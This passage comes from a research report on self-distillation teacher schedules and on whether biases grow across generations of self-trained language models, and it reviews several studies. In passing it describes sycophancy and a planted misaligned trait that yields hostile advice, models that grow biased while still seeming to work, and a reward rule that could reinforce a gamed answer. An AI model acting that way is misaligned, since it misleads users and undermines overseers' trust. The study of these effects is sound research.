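Teachers can also change during training. A fixed teacher keeps the original model's weights. A shared teacher always has the learner's current weights. Between these lies a moving average, which after each step updates the teacher's weights $\phi$ from the learner's weights $\theta$:

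$$\phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\phi + \alpha\,\theta$$

A fixed teacher limits both the benefit of training and the damage from its side effects. In the two-answer model from earlier, suppose the extra text always adds 1 to the log-odds of a right answer. With a fixed teacher, the assistant rises from 40 to 64 per cent and stops there because it matches the teacher. If the trainer then copies the learner into the teacher, the extra text adds another 1, and two such updates take the assistant to 83 and then 93 per cent. Side effects build up in the same way. If the solution cuts the odds of writing "wait" to a tenth, the learner's 5 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent with a fixed teacher and 0.05 per cent after one update.

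This may explain why experiments disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a fixed teacher was stable but held the learner back, while a moving-average teacher gave the best results. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports the same ranking for models that answer questions by searching documents. However, Kim and colleagues found that on their broad set of mathematics problems, a moving-average teacher with $\alpha = 0.05$ shortened answers more and did more harm than a fixed teacher. They describe a feedback loop in which a more confident learner becomes a more confident teacher, which makes the learner more confident still.

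At $\alpha = 0.05$, the original model's share of the teacher halves about every 14 steps and is below 1 per cent after 100 steps, although Kim and colleagues call this rate slow. In an experiment with an image generator, *PE-OPSD* (2026) got the best results from a much slower average, with $\alpha = 0.001$. After the full 500 steps, the original weights still made up about 61 per cent of that teacher. Training with a fixed teacher reached a lower maximum quality, and $\alpha = 0.1$ made the images much worse.

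Shared teachers fail more dramatically. Shenfeld and colleagues report that with a shared teacher, small random changes in token probabilities grew until training diverged. Robert and Qader write that with such a teacher, "the loop confirms itself instead of correcting itself." When a learner drifts from a fixed teacher, the gap between them widens and training pulls the learner back. A shared teacher drifts with the learner, so nothing pulls either of them back.

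In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the options directly by training an 8-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions for 100 steps. Some of the teachers stayed frozen for a set number of steps and then took a full copy of the learner's weights.

| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Copied from the learner at every step | Collapsed at step 10 |
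| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5 (collapsed at step 87) |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 71.3 |
| Fixed | 69.7 |

Copying at intervals of 3 to 20 steps gave between 59.6 and 67.3 per cent, with no clear trend, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Guo and colleagues attribute the success of the 50-step schedule to the long periods in which the teacher doesn't change. They chose $\alpha = 0.04$ to give the moving average about the same average age as the teacher on that schedule, but it still did worse.

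Copying the learner into the teacher every 50 steps had been the best schedule, but it became the worst in a run of 300 steps. The learner collapsed at step 189 and finished at zero. According to Guo and colleagues, a scheduled copy can be made during a temporary decline in the learner, and the teacher then reinforces that decline. With a moving-average teacher, the learner peaked at 79.8 per cent and ended at 71.3.

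They therefore made each copy conditional. The teacher stays frozen for a minimum period and then receives the learner's weights only if the learner's recent reward is higher than at the last copy and its longest answers aren't unusually long. With this rule, the learner finished at 80.6 per cent after only three copies. The same rule gave the best final score on biology, physics and tool use.

The condition on reward uses external evidence to choose the teacher, so the trainer's blind spots can affect the choice. If the reward came from the trainer who takes a larger total as a good sign, the pay assistant would receive more reward as it wrote 510 more often, and the rule would then copy that assistant into the teacher.

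## Do biases grow over generations of self-training?

A learner that teaches the next one can pass on its habits as well as its skills. Several groups have studied this by building chains of models, each trained on text from the previous one, and measuring a trait in every model. Some traits faded within a few generations, others lasted, and a few grew until they dominated the model's answers.

### Seven planted traits

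Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the widest range of traits. (Repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect.) They trained an existing language model on a small set of examples from another model to give it one of seven traits: a blissful, mystical tone, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, or misalignment, which showed up as reckless or hostile advice. The resulting seed model wrote the training data for the first generation, which wrote the data for the second, and so on.

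GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score of generation $j$, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\left(s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\right) \ge 15$$

Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores. But under this rule, a seed model that already scores above 85 can never qualify.

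In supervised training, each model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the next model learned to imitate those answers. Every round started from the initial model, so traits could pass between models only through the text. Most traits persisted or decayed. Faith in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets made traits last longer without making them stronger. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, a 4-billion-parameter model's bliss score stayed roughly level, and in longer runs the trait lasted at least 20 rounds.

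Roe and colleagues then repeated four of the supervised cases of amplification ten times each, changing only the random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, faith in luck grew in none of its ten repeats, and sycophancy grew in five. When they also retrained the seed model, no repeat reproduced the original rise. These results are consistent with most of the original cases being chance results selected from many trials.

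The second method used free-form documents instead of answers to questions, to imitate on a small scale how one model's text can reach the next model's training data through the web. It covered three of the traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A trait grew in 12 of 270 trials (about 4 per cent). In the clearest cases, the largest model became more blissful or more misaligned with 30 documents per round, but not with 50. These cases were somewhat more robust than the supervised ones, since one of them persisted under several changes of batch size and learning rate, although most such changes made the trait decay.

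When traits grew in these two settings, the text usually degraded. The supervised model that reached nearly the maximum score for faith in luck mostly wrote strings of lucky emojis. The misaligned document model kept its grammar but produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a partial protection, because such a model is of little use. The degradation also makes the scores harder to interpret, since full marks for a row of emojis may reflect a breakdown in style as much as a stronger belief in luck.

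### Always preferring the latest model

Roe and colleagues' third method, preference training with DPO, gave a different result. After the seed round, the preferred answer in each pair always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, without anyone judging the answers. This rule stands in for users who always like the newest model best. Each round continued from the latest weights, which also served as the reference policy.

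Under these conditions, faith in luck and bliss rose or held steady in most settings, and in some runs they nearly reached the maximum. When each round restarted from the initial model instead, the traits mostly didn't grow.

The two-answer model from earlier helps to explain the difference. Suppose an answer $y$ appears as the preferred one with probability $\pi_{j-1}(y)$ and as the rejected one with probability $\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The reward that best explains such pairs is

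$$r(y) = \log\pi_{j-1}(y) - \log\pi_0(y)$$

up to a constant for each prompt. The feedback signal is therefore just the learner's own change since the start. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one with the trait and one without, and let $L_j$ be the log-odds of the first in round $j$. Exact training on this reward gives

$$L_j - L_0 = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)(L_{j-1}-L_0) \quad \text{with carried-over weights}$$

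$$L_j - L_0 = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,(L_{j-1}-L_0) \quad \text{with restarts}$$

If the trait appears in 20 per cent of the initial model's answers and 30 per cent of the seed model's, then with $\beta = 1$ its rate in the carried-over learner rises from 30 per cent to 42, 68 and then 95, while its rate in the restarted learner stays at 30.

With $\beta$ below 1, the exact solution would amplify the trait even with restarts. Roe and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in some runs, so their restarted models probably stopped well short of that solution. This explanation fits their one exception, in which a trait grew despite restarts when they used a large dataset and kept the learning rate constant throughout the round. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

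The DPO models also showed fewer obvious signs of degradation than the others. In most of the runs where faith in luck grew, the judge's coherence scores stayed high and the variety of possible continuations increased at first. However, sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying setting, because a model can become more biased while it still appears to work. They suggest that developers limit how many preference rounds build on one another without a restart.

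### Losing variety and leaning to one side

Model collapse is the gradual loss of fluency and variety in models that train on their predecessors' output. Rare things tend to disappear first. If an expression makes up one in 1,000 of a model's sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it, and a model that learns only from that sample has no example of it to copy. Bias amplification is a shift further in a particular direction, and either effect can occur without the other.

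Keeping the original data can protect against collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous training data, prediction errors on test stories rose. When the new stories were added to the original data and all the earlier generations' output, errors stayed level or fell.

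Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why. One unit here is the error that a single round of fitting adds. If new data replace old data, every round adds another unit, for a total of 100 after 100 rounds. If data accumulate, the batch from round $i$ is only a fraction $1/i$ of the whole, and its noise adds at most $1/i^2$ units. The total then never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. If each round instead discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set, so that the dataset grows at the same rate, it adds $1/i$ units. The total is then about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps rising slowly. So the benefit comes partly from keeping the real data, not just from having more data. Accumulation was less effective for images of faces, where errors rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

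Retaining the original data keeps the learner close to whatever those data contain, including their biases. This matters for the best-known evidence that bias can grow even without collapse.

### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues tracked political bias through eleven generations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They began with 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. To write a synthetic article, the model received the title and then successive pieces of the original text, and continued each piece for 64 tokens. A separate classifier labelled the synthetic article's political leaning.

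Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 47 per cent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 48 per cent as centrist. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 per cent. Training on the model's own articles then raised it to 67.6 per cent by the sixth generation, after which it levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 per cent during this self-training, so the additional right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones. In one article about immigration policy, the first model changed "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal immigrants", and later generations added praise for Donald Trump's character.

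The articles also deteriorated and were largely incoherent by the last generation. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, still improved throughout, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so its labels for the final generations deserve less trust than those for the first few.

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies, and their conclusions changed between versions of the paper. In October 2024, they reported that two of the remedies reduced both collapse and bias. Preservation keeps some real articles in each round's training data, and Accumulation adds each round's articles to the earlier ones. By May 2025, they had added a second experiment, in which GPT-2 first trained on centrist articles alone. Preservation still worked from the balanced start, but in the new experiment it did not stop the centrist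 bias from growing.

That failure is less surprising if the real articles that Preservation kept were all centrist, because every round then supplied fresh examples of the bias. The result shows that real data can prevent collapse without preventing bias, but it doesn't show that bias grows when the real data are balanced. The version published in December 2025, *Bias Amplification* (2025), adds statistical simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, the main cause of collapse. In GPT-2, changes in bias and text quality also correlated with changes in largely different sets of neurons. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that bias growth and collapse have different causes.

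### A gap that opens early

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is a more recent experiment that measured both bias and general ability. It trained a model with half a billion parameters on about 28,000 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for five more rounds of training. In one version it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other its prompt contained three real biographies as examples. Each version ran once with weights carried over between rounds and once with restarts.

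In the bias test, each model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two related options, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table is the average, across professions, of the squared difference between the model's success rates for men and women. The ability score comes from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Gap between men and women | MMLU score (%) |
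|---|---|---|
| After training on human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| After 5 rounds, real openings, weights carried over | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| After 5 rounds, real openings, restarts | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| After 5 rounds, real examples, weights carried over | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| After 5 rounds, real examples, restarts | 18.9 | 37.3 |

When weights were carried over, the gap widened by about 3 points in the first round, while the MMLU score fell by less than 2. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness appears before the usual signs of collapse and that carrying weights over makes it worse.

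The second conclusion holds only for the biographies with real openings. With real examples in the prompt and weights carried over, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned almost to its starting value, as the model's MMLU score fell to chance. Severe collapse may therefore have hidden or erased the bias. Fine-tuning on the human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, before the model saw any synthetic text.

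### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists have a theory of how small biases grow as people pass on a language or a custom. They call it iterated learning. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply it to language models. Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of beliefs about which rule $h$ produced the examples it sees. It updates these beliefs on examples $d$ from its predecessor,

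$$P(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

then picks the most probable rule and uses it to write examples for its successor. Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a long enough chain settles on a rule that the shared prior favours. A filtering step between generations can rule out some of the candidates, and the chain then settles on a favoured rule among those that remain.

For example, suppose a learner believes that good advice mentions luck either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, and gives the 70 per cent rule a prior probability of 60 per cent. It sees only two answers from its predecessor and adopts whichever rule is then more probable, which is the 70 per cent rule if either answer mentions luck. A predecessor with that rule mentions luck at least once 91 per cent of the time, and one with the 30 per cent rule does so 51 per cent of the time. Over many generations,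 the share of learners who adopt the 70 per cent rule settles at 85 per cent. If each learner instead drew a rule at random in proportion to its beliefs, the long-run share would match the prior of 60 per cent.

With 20 answers instead of two, a learner almost always recovers its predecessor's rule, so the rule changes in only 2 to 5 per cent of generations. Larger datasets therefore make a trait more persistent, as Roe and colleagues found. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that passing on 50,000 passages at a time along a chain of fine-tuned models slowed the growth of bias but didn't eliminate it.

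Ren and colleagues tested the theory mostly by putting one generation's output into the next one's prompt, without changing any weights. In one task, a model invented acronyms and tended to choose ones that spell common words. When 4 of the first 20 examples were common words, the share of common words rose to 94 per cent by the end of the chain. The share ended at 25 per cent when a filter passed on only uncommon words.

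In a second task, the models had to work out which objects switch on a light. Without any check, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the 8 original examples. Having the model check its own rules against the examples raised the average to 7.0, and having an external program check them raised it to 7.7. The program's check is external evidence in this report's sense, and even the self-check had access to the original examples.

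They also ran repeated rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a language model as the judge of helpfulness. Answers grew steadily longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while helpfulness stayed high, but a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learner's own prior, because the judge may favour longer answers, or length may have grown because it correlates with quality, as the keyword did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

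### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Origin of the trait | Source of the next round's data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Planted | Answers from the last model, with restarts | Mostly persisted or decayed |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Planted | Latest model's answers always preferred, weights carried over | Grew reliably |
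| Wang and colleagues | Already in GPT-2 | Most likely continuation of real text | Right-leaning share rose from 54 to 68% |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Already in the model and the human data | Sampled biographies | Gap widened early, then varied |
| Ren and colleagues, acronyms | Already in the model | Last round's examples in the prompt | Grew from most starting points |

Whether a trait grows may depend most on whether it was planted or already present in the initial model. In Roe and colleagues' experiment, a supervised round starts from a model without the planted trait, and a few dozen examples restore only part of it. GPT-2 already leaned away from left-wing articles, so going back to the original model wouldn't have removed that bias. Iterated learning predicts that planted traits will fade towards the initial model's habits while its existing biases grow. Sycophancy, which is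 common in language models, grew again in half of the repeats with new random seeds, while faith in luck never did. That evidence is thin, and none of these experiments put a planted trait and an existing one through the same loop.

How a model picks its words is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, so a model that would continue a passage with a right-leaning phrase 54 per cent of the time might do so every time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a related effect with beam search, a method that searches for the most probable sequence of words. Over the chain, a language model became 2.3 times as repetitive as at the start. Deliberately overfitting the model, so that its output matched the statistics of its training data more closely, reduced this to 1.4 times. But a quarter of the overfitted model's five-token sequences appeared in the training data,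 so some of the stability may have come from memorisation.

Imitation trains the next model to match the last one, whereas preference training with DPO trains it to differ from the initial model in the same direction as before, and by more each time if the weights carry over.

Some of the disagreement may also come from what each group counts as amplification. Self-training raised GPT-2's share of right-leaning articles by 13.9 points, which would narrowly miss a threshold of 15. The scales aren't equivalent, because one is a share of articles and the other a judge's rating of strength, but one group could treat as noise a rise that the other reports as clear amplification. Model size could also matter, since the political and gender experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters, while Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion.

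### When users are part of the loop

People read what language models write, and their later messages and preferences can become training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this wider loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. Users adopt some of the model's views, the model learns them back from the users, and each side treats the other's agreement as independent evidence.

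In their formal model, one language model and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes a new noisy measurement at every step. Let $q$ be the confidence someone attaches to an estimate and $p$ the confidence that their own measurements justify. The model gives each user's view a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's view a weight $\lambda_2$:

$$q_{\text{model}} \leftarrow p_{\text{model}} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_{\text{user}}, \qquad q_{\text{user}} \leftarrow p_{\text{user}} + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{model}}$$

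Each time evidence travels from the users to the model and back, its weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence gains weight faster than new measurements arrive, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a value that is almost certainly not exactly right.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 50 round trips, an early measurement counts about 14,000 times as much as it should. Qiu and colleagues describe the condition as relatively weak, since each side needs to give the other's view only slightly more than a tenth of its stated confidence. But the condition is weak only if the model adds up the confidence of all its users. If it averaged their views instead, the factor $N-1$ would disappear and the product would be about 0.01. Qiu and colleagues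 note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when the group is larger.

The theorem also doesn't limit how wrong the final belief is. In the example with 100 users, the final estimate averages well over a thousand early measurements. If the measurements' errors are independent, the estimate's error would typically be only 2 or 3 per cent as large as that of a single measurement. The group would be far too confident but nearly right. Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence shares a bias, as it might if everyone had read the same mistaken source.

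Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and broadcast the summary. The simulated people were told how far to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. No weights changed, and unlike the users in the formal model, these agents received no new evidence from the world. They were also copies of one language model, so they may have drifted towards a view it already favoured.

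The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Focusing on concepts about morality, politics or religion, Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by the typical distance between two random concepts in the tree. On this measure, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

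They then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. The result was weaker when they followed individual users. Among the most active 1 per cent, all six variants of the analysis linked new model versions to lower diversity, but only two of the links were statistically significant, and the link on the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

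A change on those dates doesn't show that beliefs were passing from users to the model and back. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for even if it has never learned from their messages, and people can write about a narrower range of concepts without changing their minds. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why the drops occurred.

They propose randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Such a trial could show whether the answers change what users believe or prefer. Researchers would need an AI company's own records to see whether those changes carry over into later models through training, and whether user feedback comes to favour the latest model, as it did by design in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment.
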